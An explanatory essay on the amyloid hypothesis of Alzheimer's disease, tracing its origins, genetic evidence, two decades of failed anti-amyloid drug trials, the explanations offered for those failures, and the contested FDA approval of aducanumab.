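# The Amyloid Hypothesis in Alzheimer's Research and the Lock-in of a Dominant Paradigm

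## What does the amyloid hypothesis say, and why was it believed?

Alzheimer's disease is the most common form of dementia, the progressive loss of memory, reasoning and eventually the ability to manage daily life. An estimated 40 million people worldwide have it. Under a microscope, the brains of people who die with it show two kinds of abnormal deposit. Plaques, which lie between brain cells, are clumps of a short protein fragment called amyloid-beta (Aβ). Tangles, which form inside neurons, are twisted threads of a different protein, tau. The amyloid hypothesis is the claim that the build-up of amyloid-beta starts the disease, and that the tangles, the death of neurons and the dementia follow from it.

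Since the early 1990s, the amyloid hypothesis has been the leading account of Alzheimer's disease and the main guide to drug development. Some critics think it was wrong from the beginning, while others think it was reasonable but took up too much of the field's money and attention for too long. Two of its founders, the Harvard neurologist Dennis Selkoe and the British geneticist John Hardy, still defended it in *The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease at 25 years* (2016), where they called amyloid-beta the most extensively validated target for treatment.

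### Joining a rare disease to a common one

In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described the case of Auguste Deter, who had developed dementia by the age of 51 and died at 55. Using a silver stain, he saw plaques, tangles and shrinkage in her brain. The Czech psychiatrist Oskar Fischer reported 12 cases with plaques in 1907, but Emil Kraepelin, Alzheimer's superior in Munich and a founder of modern psychiatry, named the condition after Alzheimer, as Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* recounts. For about seventy years doctors used that name only for patients under 65. They called older people who lost their memory senile, and blamed hardened arteries or age.

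In the 1970s a few researchers began to question the age limit. When they examined the brains of old people who had died senile, they often, but not always, found the plaques and tangles that Alzheimer had drawn, and they argued that much of senility was Alzheimer's disease. APM Reports (2019) describes how Robert Butler, the first director of the US National Institute on Aging, took up the argument and told Congress that Alzheimer's was "the polio of geriatrics", a disease that research could abolish. Butler believed that the public would pay to attack a specific disease but not to study ageing in general. Zaven Khachaturian, one of the institute's first employees, later recalled that "we defined it very broadly" to bring in funding.

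*Plaques, tangles and Alzheimer's disease*, a 1982 editorial in the journal *Psychological Medicine*, treated the early and late dementias as one disease process and described that view as broadly accepted. But it also noted that in extreme old age, people with dementia may have many plaques and few or no tangles.

The merger had a decent scientific basis, since many of the brains did look alike, but it also affected how people interpreted later evidence. Once the two conditions shared a name, anything a geneticist discovered in a handful of families with early dementia seemed like a clue to the dementia of millions. And because pathologists required plaques for the diagnosis, the observation that everyone with Alzheimer's disease has plaques meant little. *Primary age-related tauopathy and the amyloid cascade hypothesis* lists that observation among the arguments that strengthened the hypothesis,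 and calls it tautological.

### How cells make amyloid-beta, and why it clumps

Amyloid-beta begins as a stretch inside a much longer protein, the amyloid precursor protein (APP). The form of APP common in neurons is a chain of 695 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It spans the cell's outer membrane, with most of its length outside the cell and a short tail inside. Enzymes called secretases can cut APP by either of two routes, which *Alzheimer's Disease Animal Models* describes.

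On the harmless route, alpha-secretase cuts first, in the middle of the amyloid-beta stretch, so no amyloid-beta can form. On the other route, beta-secretase cuts first, at the front end of the stretch, and leaves a stub of 99 amino acids in the membrane. Gamma-secretase then cuts that stub within the membrane and releases amyloid-beta. Healthy people produce amyloid-beta all the time, and the brain normally breaks it down or clears it away.

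The length of the fragment depends on how far gamma-secretase trims it. Selkoe and Hardy explain that the enzyme first cuts near the inner face of the membrane, leaving a piece of 48 or 49 units, and then trims that piece from the end, three or four units at a time. A 49-unit piece shortens to 46, then 43, then 40. A 48-unit piece shortens to 45 and then 42. If the enzyme releases the pieces early, more of them are long.

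Aβ42 has two more amino acids than Aβ40. They come from the part of APP that was buried in the fatty membrane, and they repel water. In the watery fluid around cells, water-repelling parts of neighbouring molecules tend to stick together. Aβ42 molecules therefore gather into small soluble clusters, called oligomers, and stack into long fibres, which build up into plaques. Aβ40 clumps much less readily and may even hinder the process. This is why much of the argument concerns the ratio of Aβ42 to Aβ40 rather than the total amount.

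In the current form of the hypothesis, Aβ42 accumulates because the brain makes too much of it or clears too little. Oligomers and plaques injure the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal, and provoke the brain's immune cells. Somehow this leads the protein tau to pick up too many phosphate groups and aggregate into tangles. Neurons fail and die, and after perhaps two or three decades the person has dementia. Early versions of the hypothesis attributed the damage to plaques. Oligomers became prominent later, partly because plaques turned out to be a poor guide to how ill a person was.

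### The evidence that persuaded people

Until 1984 nobody knew what the deposits were made of. That year George Glenner and Caine Wong, at the University of California, San Diego, purified amyloid from the blood vessels of the brain, where it also collects, and worked out the order of its first 24 amino acids. Their report, *Alzheimer's disease* (1984), stated that the protein resembled nothing sequenced before. They suspected that it came from a precursor in the blood, but neurons make plenty of the precursor, APP, themselves.

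Within months, a second paper by Glenner and Wong (1984), *Alzheimer's disease and Down's syndrome*, reported the same protein in the brain of an adult with Down syndrome. People with Down syndrome have three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two, so Glenner and Wong predicted that the genetic defect in Alzheimer's disease would lie on that chromosome. *Amyloid plaque core protein in Alzheimer disease and Down syndrome* (Masters, Simms and colleagues, 1985) showed that the plaques themselves consist of almost the same fragment, about 40 amino acids long. In 1987, several groups isolated the APP gene and found it on chromosome 21.

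Down syndrome remains one of the better arguments for amyloid. *On the Therapeutic Use of Monoclonal Antibodies Against Amyloid Plaques* (Costa, 2024), a review otherwise quite sceptical of the hypothesis, reports that nearly everyone with the condition has the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease by the age of 40, and that dementia begins at about 55 on average. The order of events also fits the hypothesis. Selkoe and Hardy point to people with Down syndrome who died of other causes in their early to mid teens, whose brains already held loose, diffuse plaques but no tangles. In the 1980s, the obvious weakness of the argument was that chromosome 21 carries many genes besides APP. Rare cases reported in 1998 and 2006 largely answered this objection. People with an extra piece of the chromosome that left out APP had features of Down syndrome without Alzheimer's disease, while people with an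 extra copy of APP alone got Alzheimer's disease without Down syndrome.

The discovery of a mutation in the APP gene excited the field. In the mid-1980s Carol Jennings, a schoolteacher in Nottingham, wrote to Hardy's group in London that her father and several of his siblings had developed Alzheimer's disease in their fifties. Earlier work had seemed to rule out APP as the cause of inherited cases, because in some families the disease was not inherited along with the gene. Hardy's group suspected that different families had different faulty genes and that pooling the families had hidden the causes, so they concentrated on Jennings's. *Segregation of a missense mutation in the amyloid precursor protein gene*, published by Goate, Chartier-Harlin and colleagues in February 1991, reported a change of a single amino acid in APP, just past the end of the amyloid-beta stretch and therefore close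 to where gamma-secretase cuts. A second, unrelated family had the same change. The researchers concluded only that mutations in APP could cause some cases of the disease.

The mutations provided evidence that autopsies could not, because a mutation is present from conception, decades before the damage, and so cannot be a product of the disease. A plaque found at autopsy could have either caused the damage or resulted from it.

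Most families with early-onset disease had no APP mutation, and in many of them the fault lay somewhere on chromosome 14. Sherrington, Rogaev and colleagues (1995), in *Cloning of a gene bearing missense mutations in early-onset familial Alzheimer's disease*, narrowed the region down, isolated at least 19 gene transcripts from it, and found the mutations in one of them. The gene, now called presenilin 1, coded for an unfamiliar protein that appeared to cross the membrane several times and had no evident connection with amyloid. In 1996, researchers found that presenilin mutations raise the proportion of Aβ42, and by 1999 they had worked out that this happens because presenilin is the cutting part of gamma-secretase. Geneticists studying affected families had found the enzyme that makes amyloid without having to assume anything about amyloid. Selkoe and Hardy understandably call this the linchpin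 of the case.

The evidence from presenilin mutations leaves some room for argument. The mutations make presenilin trim amyloid less efficiently, which leaves longer forms of it. One group of researchers has proposed that the brain is harmed by the loss of the enzyme's function rather than by the longer amyloid. Selkoe and Hardy reply that carriers develop normally until middle age, and that more than 99% of people with Alzheimer's disease have normal presenilin. But if presenilin mutations are too rare to support a general theory of lost presenilin function, they are also too rare to show, by themselves, what starts the disease in everyone else.

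The main genetic clue to the common, late-onset form of Alzheimer's was ApoE4, a gene variant that researchers linked to the disease in 1993. It raises the risk of the disease without making it certain. Later work tied it to poorer clearance of amyloid-beta from the brain, which is consistent with the amyloid hypothesis.

Researchers still lacked an animal in which they could watch the process unfold. *Alzheimer-type neuropathology in transgenic mice overexpressing V717F beta-amyloid precursor protein* (1995) introduced the first convincing one, a mouse that had a human APP gene altered at the same position as in the Jennings family and that developed plaques. *Correlative Memory Deficits, Aβ Elevation, and Amyloid Plaques in Transgenic Mice* (1996) reported on a second strain, with a different APP mutation, whose memory also declined. These mice performed normally on tests of spatial memory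 at three months but badly by nine to ten months, as their Aβ40 rose fivefold and their Aβ42 and Aβ43 fourteenfold.

These results were impressive, and drug companies could now test drugs on the mice. But the mice made far more APP than any person does, and they reproduced only the first half of the proposed sequence, developing neither tangles nor the widespread death of neurons. Selkoe and Hardy attribute the missing tangles to the mice's lack of human tau, and mice bred in 2001 to carry mutant human versions of both proteins did develop both plaques and tangles. Even so, a mouse engineered to overproduce amyloid can show only what too much amyloid does, not whether amyloid is what goes wrong first in an 80-year-old with ordinary genes.

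### What Hardy and Higgins wrote in 1992

The hypothesis got its name midway through these discoveries, before presenilin and the mice. In 1991, Hardy and David Allsop published an early version, *Amyloid deposition as the central event in the aetiology of Alzheimer's disease*, which gave the order of events as amyloid deposition, then changes in tau and tangles, then the death of neurons. They expected this order in all cases, whatever the trigger. The version usually cited came a year later. Hardy and Gerald Higgins typed it up over a long weekend and sent it to *Science*, which, Hardy told Quanta Magazine, accepted it without changes. Other papers have since cited it more than 10,000 times.

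In the central sentence of *Alzheimer's disease*, Hardy and Higgins (1992) called amyloid deposition "the causative agent of Alzheimer's pathology" and said that the tangles, cell loss, vascular damage and dementia "follow as the direct result". *On the Inadequacy of the Current Transgenic Animal Models of Alzheimer's Disease* quotes this sentence in full. The rest of their paper is more careful. Hardy and Higgins acknowledged that the known APP mutations explained only a small proportion of cases and that most cases arise sporadically, with no clear inheritance. They reasoned that there must be other causes, which would act by triggering amyloid deposition.

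Their main example was injury. Head trauma is associated with Alzheimer's disease, and boxers can develop a dementia with both amyloid deposits and tangles. Hardy and Higgins also stated that amyloid is deposited "as an acute response to neuronal injury" in people and animals, perhaps because stressed neurons make more APP. They supposed that the disturbance would usually pass, but that in some people it would set off the whole cascade.

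If injured neurons produce amyloid, then finding amyloid next to injured neurons does not show which came first. Hardy and Higgins proposed that amyloid, however it arises, causes everything that follows in the disease. An opponent could accept the same observations and conclude that amyloid is mostly a reaction to some other damage. The autopsies and the head-injury data fit both readings. The mutations supported Hardy and Higgins's reading, but only in the families that had them.

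Two other parts of the argument were loose. Hardy and Higgins suggested that amyloid leads to tangles by raising the level of calcium inside neurons, which then drives the changes in tau, but they admitted that the steps in between were unknown. And their leading candidates for the molecule that starts the cascade were the longer pieces of APP that contain amyloid-beta, rather than amyloid-beta itself. *An Alternative View of Familial Alzheimer's Disease Genetics* (2023) emphasizes this general point, arguing that the 1992 hypothesis is valid but that the field has read it too narrowly, and that the real cause is the 99-unit stub left behind when beta-secretase cuts APP. Much of the early genetic evidence concerns APP and how enzymes cut it, so it fits a theory about the stub as well as one about amyloid-beta.

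Hardy later summed up his reasoning for Quanta Magazine: if amyloid causes the disease in one family, "maybe amyloid is the cause in all cases". That is a good way to arrive at a hypothesis, and this one also had practical attractions that its rivals lacked. Other proposed causes at the time included slow viruses, aluminium and "accelerated aging", but chemists could not tell from these what to make. The amyloid hypothesis named a molecule, and the secretases gave drug companies enzymes to block. Hardy credited some of the paper's success to its style. *The rare and the common*, a history of how researchers joined the two forms of the disease, quotes his remark that "even a venture capitalist or a corporate CEO" could read it to the end.

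### The early doubts

Some of the evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis predates it. In a small autopsy study, *Clinico-pathologic studies in dementia* (1988), six of nine very old people without dementia had numerous plaques. Plaque counts distinguished poorly between people with and without dementia. Tangles were a better indicator, since everyone with numerous tangles in the cortex had dementia.

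The number of plaques was also a poor guide to how ill a patient was. *Physical basis of cognitive alterations in Alzheimer's disease* (1991) compared scores on three mental tests with the brains of 15 patients and 9 people with normal brains. The scores correlated only weakly with plaques and tangles, but very strongly with the density of synapses. A year earlier, *Synapse loss in frontal cortex biopsies in Alzheimer's disease* (1990) had reported a similar link with synapses in tissue from eight living patients with mild to moderate disease. These samples are tiny, but the finding about plaques has held up. Brain scans for amyloid, introduced in the 2000s, showed plaques in roughly a third of older people with normal cognition and none in a quarter to a third of people with dementia, according to APM Reports.

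Defenders replied early on that people with plaques but no dementia may have the disease at a stage nobody has noticed. Five of the six people with plaques in the 1988 study had been declining on yearly tests, though too mildly for a diagnosis. *Very mild Alzheimer's disease* made the same argument, proposing that truly normal ageing may involve no plaques at all. *Neuropathological Indexes of Alzheimer's Disease in Demented and Nondemented Persons* partly fits this view. Among people who died at 80 or older, the five healthy controls had very few plaques, while almost all of the 37 people with dementia had many. However, those with dementia had many plaques regardless of how severe it was.

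On the whole, this answer to the autopsy findings is fair, because something that starts a disease decades before death need not keep pace with the damage at the end. But it also weakens the case for the most obvious treatment, clearing amyloid. If amyloid acts early and tangles and dying neurons then drive the disease, doing so in a person who already has dementia might achieve very little.

The remaining doubt was how many patients these mutations could account for. *Early-onset Alzheimer's disease caused by mutations at codon 717* (1991) reported a second harmful mutation at the same position in APP, which strengthened the case that such mutations cause disease. But it also noted that the original mutation had been found in only five more of about 100 affected families. Schellenberg, Anderson and colleagues also found that APP mutations were rare, in *APP717, APP693, and PRIP gene mutations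 are rare in Alzheimer disease*. The 1991 paper on the Jennings family had already stated that families with late-onset disease showed no link to chromosome 21. The strongest evidence therefore came from a small minority of patients, and it was extended to everyone else with the disease because their brains looked similar under the microscope.

The neuroscientist Karl Herrup, a long-standing critic, thinks the hypothesis was entirely reasonable to propose in the 1992 paper. In *Fallacies in Neuroscience*, Herrup (2022) objects that researchers later began to treat it as a fact. He accepts that plaques accompany the disease, that amyloid-beta is toxic to neurons, and that amyloid changes come before the others, but he argues that none of this proves causation. Grey hair also comes before dementia. The comparison is a little unfair, because some mutations that affect amyloid give their carriers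 Alzheimer's disease at around 50, and nobody has found a similar genetic link for grey hair. But it is about right for the evidence on patients without such mutations, and the way to get better evidence was to remove amyloid from people and see what happened.

### How a drug trial works

Companies test a new drug in phases. Phase 1 gives it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to look for harm and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it in patients, typically up to a few hundred, to compare doses and look for early signs that it works. Phase 3 is the large, expensive test that regulators usually rely on for approval. In Alzheimer's disease, a Phase 3 trial can involve well over a thousand people and about 18 months of treatment. Costa lists 1,795 and 1,736 participants for two recent trials.

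Researchers randomly assign patients in the trial to receive either the drug or a placebo, an inactive copy, and ideally neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received which. Alzheimer's trials badly need these safeguards because patients decline at very different speeds, some hardly change for a year, and hopeful families and doctors can easily see improvement where there is none. The researchers also choose a primary endpoint in advance, which is the main result they will use to judge the drug. If the drug misses it, they may still search the data for a group of patients who seemed to benefit. Such post hoc findings can suggest the next trial, but if researchers search enough groups, some will seem to have benefited just by chance.

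The most important endpoint in the recent trials is the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, or CDR-SB. A trained rater interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then scores six areas: memory, orientation, judgement, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. Each score runs from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe), so the total runs from 0 to 18. Suppose that over 18 months the placebo group worsens by 2 points and the treated group by 1.5. A company could truthfully describe this result as a 25% slowing of decline, and a sceptic could describe it just as truthfully as a difference of half a point on an 18-point scale.

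Trials also measure amyloid itself with PET scans, which detect a radioactive tracer that sticks to plaques. Researchers express the result in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is the average for healthy young adults and 100 is the average for typical Alzheimer's patients. Plaque level is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. It can be measured faster than dementia and with much less noise. But lowering the plaque level helps a patient only if amyloid is driving that patient's decline, which is what the trials are meant to test.

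## Why did a run of failed trials not end the effort?

Drug companies first tried to clear amyloid-beta from patients in 2000, and for the next two decades no large trial clearly succeeded. In *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs*, Karran and Hardy (2014) reviewed six drugs that had finished Phase 3 in the previous five years and found that none had met its main goal. Hardy had co-written the 1992 paper that named the hypothesis, but he and Karran bluntly criticized the quality of the work. They concluded that "hope is no substitute for hard data" and that some of the drugs had never had much chance.

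A failed trial counts against the amyloid hypothesis only if the drug did what its makers intended. Tarenflurbil plainly did not. In laboratory cells it shifted gamma-secretase towards shorter, less sticky fragments, but only at roughly a hundred times the concentration it reached in the brains of mice. Its developer still ran a trial of 1,684 patients. The drug failed, but researchers learned little about amyloid from the result. The failures in the table are harder to dismiss.

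| Drug and mechanism | Patients | Result | Explanations offered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN1792: a vaccine that provokes antibodies to amyloid-beta | 80, then 372, with mild to moderate disease | Dosing stopped in 2002 after brain inflammation | Unsafe immune reaction; later, treatment too late |
| Semagacestat: blocks gamma-secretase | 1,537 in the main published trial, mild to moderate | Stopped in 2010; patients got worse | The enzyme has other functions; treatment too late |
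| Bapineuzumab: antibody that binds plaques | About 4,500, mild to moderate | No benefit (2012) | Too little plaque removed; some patients had no amyloid |
| Solanezumab, EXPEDITION 1 and 2: antibody that binds single, soluble amyloid-beta molecules | 2,052, mild to moderate | No benefit (2012) | Treatment too late for moderate cases; some patients had no amyloid |
| Solanezumab, EXPEDITION3 | 2,129 with mild dementia and confirmed amyloid | No significant benefit (2016) | Wrong form of amyloid; dose too low; still too late |
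| Verubecestat: blocks beta-secretase | 1,958 with mild to moderate disease; 1,454 not yet demented | Stopped in 2017 and 2018; the second group got worse | The enzyme has other functions; treatment too late |
| Crenezumab: antibody that favours oligomers | About 1,600 with very mild or mild disease and confirmed amyloid | Stopped in 2019 for lack of effect | Treatment too late; wrong form of amyloid |
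| Gantenerumab: antibody that binds plaques | 1,965 with very mild or mild disease and confirmed amyloid | No significant benefit (2022) | Too little plaque removed |
| Solanezumab, A4 | 1,169 with amyloid but no symptoms | No benefit (2023) | Wrong form of amyloid; plaques kept growing |

### What happened in the trials

The first attempt was based on experiments in mice bred to develop plaques. When researchers injected these mice with amyloid-beta, the mice made antibodies that prevented or reduced the plaques. The Irish company Elan tried the same approach in patients, using its vaccine AN1792. Elan halted the injections in January 2002, after some patients in the second trial developed meningoencephalitis, an inflammation of the brain and its lining.

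*Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients Immunized with AN1792* (Vellas, Black and colleagues, 2009) later compared 25 vaccinated patients who had produced plenty of antibodies with 30 who had received a placebo. After 4.6 years, the antibody group had lost 25% less of their ability to manage daily life, although the two groups did about equally well on standard cognitive tests. Several of the researchers worked for Elan or its partner Wyeth. The comparison is also weakened by selection, because only about a fifth of the vaccinated patients had responded so strongly. People whose immune systems respond well to a vaccine may be healthier, and randomisation no longer guards against that once researchers pick out the responders.

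*Persistent neuropathological effects 14 years following amyloid-β immunization in Alzheimer's disease* (Nicoll, Buckland and colleagues, 2019) describes autopsies of 22 people from the first trial. Sixteen of them had received the vaccine and had confirmed Alzheimer's disease. Fourteen of the 16 showed signs of plaque removal, and in five the plaques had almost disappeared. Two of those five died about 14 years after their injections, still nearly free of plaque. Yet all five had progressed to severe dementia, and tangles had spread widely through their brains.

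Patches of cortex without plaques had fewer tangles, as the amyloid hypothesis would predict. The autopsies included only one placebo patient with Alzheimer's disease, so they cannot show whether the vaccine slowed anyone's decline. But they do show that removing nearly all the plaque from a person with established dementia does not necessarily stop the disease. The same group had reached this conclusion in 2008 from two patients.

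Eli Lilly's semagacestat blocked gamma-secretase so that the brain would make less amyloid-beta. Lilly stopped the Phase 3 trials in August 2010 when its safety board saw that patients on the drug were doing worse than those on placebo, according to a conference report, Alzforum's *Paris*. Patients on the drug also had more skin cancer. Gamma-secretase cuts many proteins besides APP, including Notch, which cells use to signal to one another. *Peripheral and central effects of γ-secretase inhibition by semagacestat in Alzheimer’s disease* suggests that blocking one of these other cuts may have harmed cognition.

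It is less clear whether semagacestat lowered amyloid-beta in patients' brains. *Fluid Biomarkers in Clinical Trials of Alzheimer's Disease Therapeutics* describes how single doses sharply cut its production in healthy volunteers, but spinal fluid samples from the Phase 3 trial showed no drop. In 2014 Karran and Hardy wrote that researchers had "definitively established" that the drug hit its target in people, and that its failure had closed off this line of treatment. Two years later Hardy, this time with Selkoe, wrote that nobody had direct proof that the drug lowered amyloid-beta in humans, and that the failure should not have discouraged work on safer versions. The second reading was certainly more favorable to the hypothesis, though the spinal fluid results came out between the two papers and may account for part of the change.

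Companies had meanwhile turned to infusing manufactured antibodies, which avoided provoking a patient's whole immune system. Elan and Wyeth expected their antibody, bapineuzumab, to attach to plaques and attract immune cells that would clear them. In a Phase 2 trial of 234 patients, no dose worked better than the placebo. When researchers pooled the doses, patients who had received every infusion seemed to benefit, as did patients without the ApoE4 gene variant. Elan and Wyeth started Phase 3 before the final results were in.

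Higher doses of bapineuzumab caused brain swelling and small bleeds, now called amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), so the companies had to keep the dose low. Among the ApoE4 carriers who had scans, treated patients finished with somewhat less plaque than the placebo group, but no less than they had at the start. Karran and Hardy concluded that the benefit of clearing plaque from patients "remains to be tested".

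Lilly's solanezumab targeted soluble amyloid-beta rather than plaques. Lilly hoped that if the antibody bound amyloid-beta in the blood, more would drain out of the brain and the plaques would gradually dissolve. This had not worked in mice that already had plaques. The EXPEDITION 1 trial missed its goals, but its mildest patients declined more slowly on a cognitive test than those on placebo. The researchers had planned in advance to analyze mild patients separately, so this was a better clue than most subgroup results. To test it, they changed the main goal of EXPEDITION 2, which was still running, but that trial missed the new goal too.

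Among the mild patients from both trials combined, cognitive decline was about 34% slower on solanezumab than on placebo. Selkoe and Hardy called this "a probable signal" and wrote that the lack of benefit in moderate patients proved that treatment should start early. Lilly then ran EXPEDITION3 in mild patients only. Honig's *Trial of Solanezumab for Mild Dementia Due to Alzheimer's Disease* reported no significant effect on cognitive decline. On a common 30-point test, the treated patients lost 3.17 points and the placebo group lost 3.66.

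Good genetic evidence supported blocking beta-secretase, the other enzyme needed to make amyloid-beta. A rare APP variant, A673T, makes the enzyme cut less often throughout life, and its carriers have a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease. Merck's verubecestat reduced amyloid-beta in patients' spinal fluid by well over half. It did not help people with mild to moderate dementia, and in the second trial, in people with memory problems but no dementia, those who took it scored worse than those on placebo. *Therapeutic agents for Alzheimer’s disease* reports that the hippocampus, a region important for memory, shrank faster on verubecestat, and that a similar drug, lanabecestat, also worsened cognition.

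Researchers had foreseen this danger. In a 2014 paper, Robert Vassar, who had helped discover beta-secretase, warned that the brain needs the enzyme to guide growing nerve fibres and maintain synapses (Guth, 2026, *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*). Before any of the Phase 3 results, Selkoe and Hardy also acknowledged that blocking the enzyme might cause harm over time because it has many other targets.

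Genentech's crenezumab had looked mildly promising in Phase 2, again in the mildest patients, but two Phase 3 trials ended early because they were unlikely to succeed. A separate trial tested the drug in members of a large Colombian family who carried a presenilin mutation but did not yet have symptoms, and in 2022 it too ended without a clear benefit. Roche had stopped one trial of gantenerumab in 2014 and later tested a higher dose. The new trials failed in late 2022. Amyloid fell below the threshold for a positive scan in only a little over a quarter of the treated patients, far fewer than Roche had hoped.

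### Which explanations were predictions?

Supporters of a theory can always blame a failed test on something other than its central claim, and sometimes they are right. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by the changes its supporters make after a failure. He called the programme progressive if those changes predict something new that turns out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain the failure away. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis made at least four such changes, and some fared much better than others.

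The explanation that did best was that the failed drugs had removed too little plaque. Karran and Hardy published it in 2014, before anyone had a drug that removed most of the plaque from large numbers of patients. It implied that such a drug might help where bapineuzumab had not. Two later antibodies that clear far more plaque, lecanemab and donanemab, did slow decline modestly in Phase 3, so the prediction was right at least about the direction of the effect. Schneider-Joseph, an engineer who works in AI safety and spent six months reading the Alzheimer's literature, emphasizes this pattern in the essay *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*, noting that bapineuzumab, solanezumab, crenezumab and gantenerumab were all poor at clearing plaque and all failed.

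This is consistent with the cases of the five vaccinated patients who died with dementia despite having hardly any plaque, since a treatment can slow a disease without stopping it. But their cases suggested early on that the benefit would be limited in people who already had dementia.

One explanation for the failures was that some patients in the trials had no amyloid. Scans during the bapineuzumab and solanezumab trials showed that about a quarter of the patients with mild disease had no amyloid deposits, so an anti-amyloid drug could not have helped them. Nicoll and colleagues similarly found at autopsy that five of their 22 patients had a disease other than Alzheimer's, such as Lewy body disease or damage from poor blood supply. This explanation was true and led to better trials, but it could not fully account for the failures. If a drug slows decline by 30% in people with amyloid and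 does nothing for the other quarter, the trial will still show a slowing of about 22%. EXPEDITION3 admitted only patients with confirmed amyloid, and solanezumab failed again.

One explanation was that treatment came too late. After semagacestat failed, the neurologist Marwan Sabbagh suggested to MDedge that the problem might be "poor timing rather than poor efficacy", because patients already have most of their plaque by the time symptoms appear. This reasoning fits the order of events seen on scans. It has also been convenient, because after each failure there was an earlier stage left to try. Patients with moderate disease had not benefited, so Lilly ran a trial in patients with mild disease. When that failed, the neurologist Ishii recommended that anti-amyloid trials continue in people with early disease or no noticeable symptoms.

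The A4 trial tested people at that stage. It gave solanezumab or a placebo for about four and a half years to older people with raised amyloid but normal cognition. *Pre-Randomization Predictors of Study Discontinuation* reports 1,169 participants. Solanezumab did not slow the decline in their cognitive scores. Amyloid kept building up in both groups, by 11.6 centiloids with solanezumab and 19.3 with placebo, according to *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer’s disease*.

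Karran and Hardy had written that the amyloid hypothesis, as they understood it, would be invalid if a drug prevented or significantly delayed amyloid deposition without affecting how many people developed dementia. In the A4 trial, solanezumab cut amyloid build-up by about 40% and made no difference to cognition, which comes close to meeting that condition. But the participants already had plaques when they started, and the trial's main measure was test scores rather than cases of dementia, so a defender can fairly say that the condition has not been met.

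The best evidence that earlier treatment helps comes from a trial of gantenerumab in people with inherited mutations. The original trial failed, but some participants stayed on the drug at higher doses. Among 22 who had no symptoms and took it for an average of eight years, the risk of progressing to dementia was about half that of a comparison group. Guth, who is otherwise scathing about amyloid drugs, treats this as the first sign that early treatment might work. But the group was tiny, everyone in it knew they were taking the drug, and the comparison group was not randomly assigned.

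No trial in the table gave people without symptoms a drug that removed most of their plaque. Trials that started early, such as A4, used weak drugs, and the patients whose plaque AN1792 cleared well already had dementia. The trials therefore leave open whether treatment came too late. Schneider-Joseph has made that claim more testable by predicting that within 12 years a treatment aimed only at amyloid will slow cognitive decline by at least 75% in a randomised trial. He says he would give up the prediction sooner if a safe drug cleared amyloid very well before symptoms and still slowed decline by far less than that.

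After solanezumab failed, many researchers said it had targeted the wrong form of amyloid, binding harmless single molecules when it should have bound oligomers or plaques. But crenezumab, which binds oligomers, also failed. So did bapineuzumab and gantenerumab, which bind plaques, and supporters attributed those failures to dose. Each explanation could be correct for its own drug, but together they allowed almost any failure to be blamed on the antibody rather than the hypothesis. Karran and Hardy acknowledged this problem, writing that it is hard to say what would be a clinical test of the hypothesis without knowing what amyloid does at each stage.

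After crenezumab failed, the biochemist Michael Wolfe, quoted by Guth, gave three possible reasons why anti-amyloid drugs had not worked: they were given too late, targeted the wrong form of amyloid, or blocked an enzyme with other important functions. He thought the most likely explanation was "a combination of these reasons". He may well be right, but researchers cannot use such a broad explanation to decide which trial to run next or when to stop.

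The programme was partly progressive by Lakatos's standard. Its supporters correctly expected better plaque removal to matter, and they had warned that blocking beta-secretase might do harm. Their claims about timing have led to real tests, with mostly negative results so far, while their claims about the form of amyloid mostly protected the hypothesis from refutation. It took trials in many thousands of patients to establish this record, but it is better than the programme's harshest critics allow.

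### Aducanumab

Aducanumab brought the scientific argument into drug regulation. Biogen developed it from antibodies found in healthy old people. In an early trial, all 165 participants had amyloid on a scan. Within a year, the highest dose reduced plaque almost to the minimum level required to enter the trial, and patients on the higher doses declined more slowly. Selkoe and Hardy described this as "a big signal in a small proof-of-concept trial". Biogen skipped Phase 2 and in 2015 began two identical Phase 3 trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which together enrolled about 3,300 patients with confirmed amyloid and either mild impairment or mild dementia.

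In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, for futility, because an interim analysis of their pooled data indicated that neither had a realistic chance of success. Patients had kept attending trial visits while the analysis was under way. Seven months later, with the additional data, Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than the placebo group on the CDR-SB, a difference of 0.39 points. In ENGAGE, patients on the same dose had declined 2% more than the placebo group.

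Biogen attributed the conflict to dosing. ENGAGE had started slightly earlier, before a rule change allowed ApoE4 carriers to receive the full dose, so its patients had received less of the drug on average. This explanation is plausible, but it was post hoc. Biogen could have run a third trial to check it, but instead applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

The FDA's reviewers disagreed, and an agency statistician thought the evidence inadequate. In November 2020 an advisory committee of outside experts considered whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked, given everything else that was known. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. On whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the underlying disease process, five voted yes and six were uncertain. The FDA did not ask the committee whether removing plaque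 would be enough to justify approval.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug on that basis through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to finish it.

Three members of the committee resigned. Scientific American's *Alzheimer's, Inc*, an opinion piece highly critical of the field, points out that Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year although about 40% of patients on the high dose had had brain swelling or bleeding. Biogen halved the price within months. In 2022 Medicare, which insures most older Americans, decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and very few people took it. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in January 2024, saying it wanted to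 concentrate on other Alzheimer's treatments, including lecanemab. It also cancelled the confirmatory trial, so the conflict between the two original trials is unlikely to be resolved.

### How plaque became the goal and the definition

Aducanumab was very good at removing plaque, and Samorodnitsky suggests in *What now for the amyloid hypothesis?* that it may have won approval because this made it a success by the hypothesis's own standard. But for plaque to be a good surrogate endpoint, drugs that remove it should reliably help patients, and those that remove more should help more. In 2021 the evidence for this was poor. Aducanumab had removed a good deal of plaque in both the EMERGE and ENGAGE trials, but patients had benefited in at most one of them.

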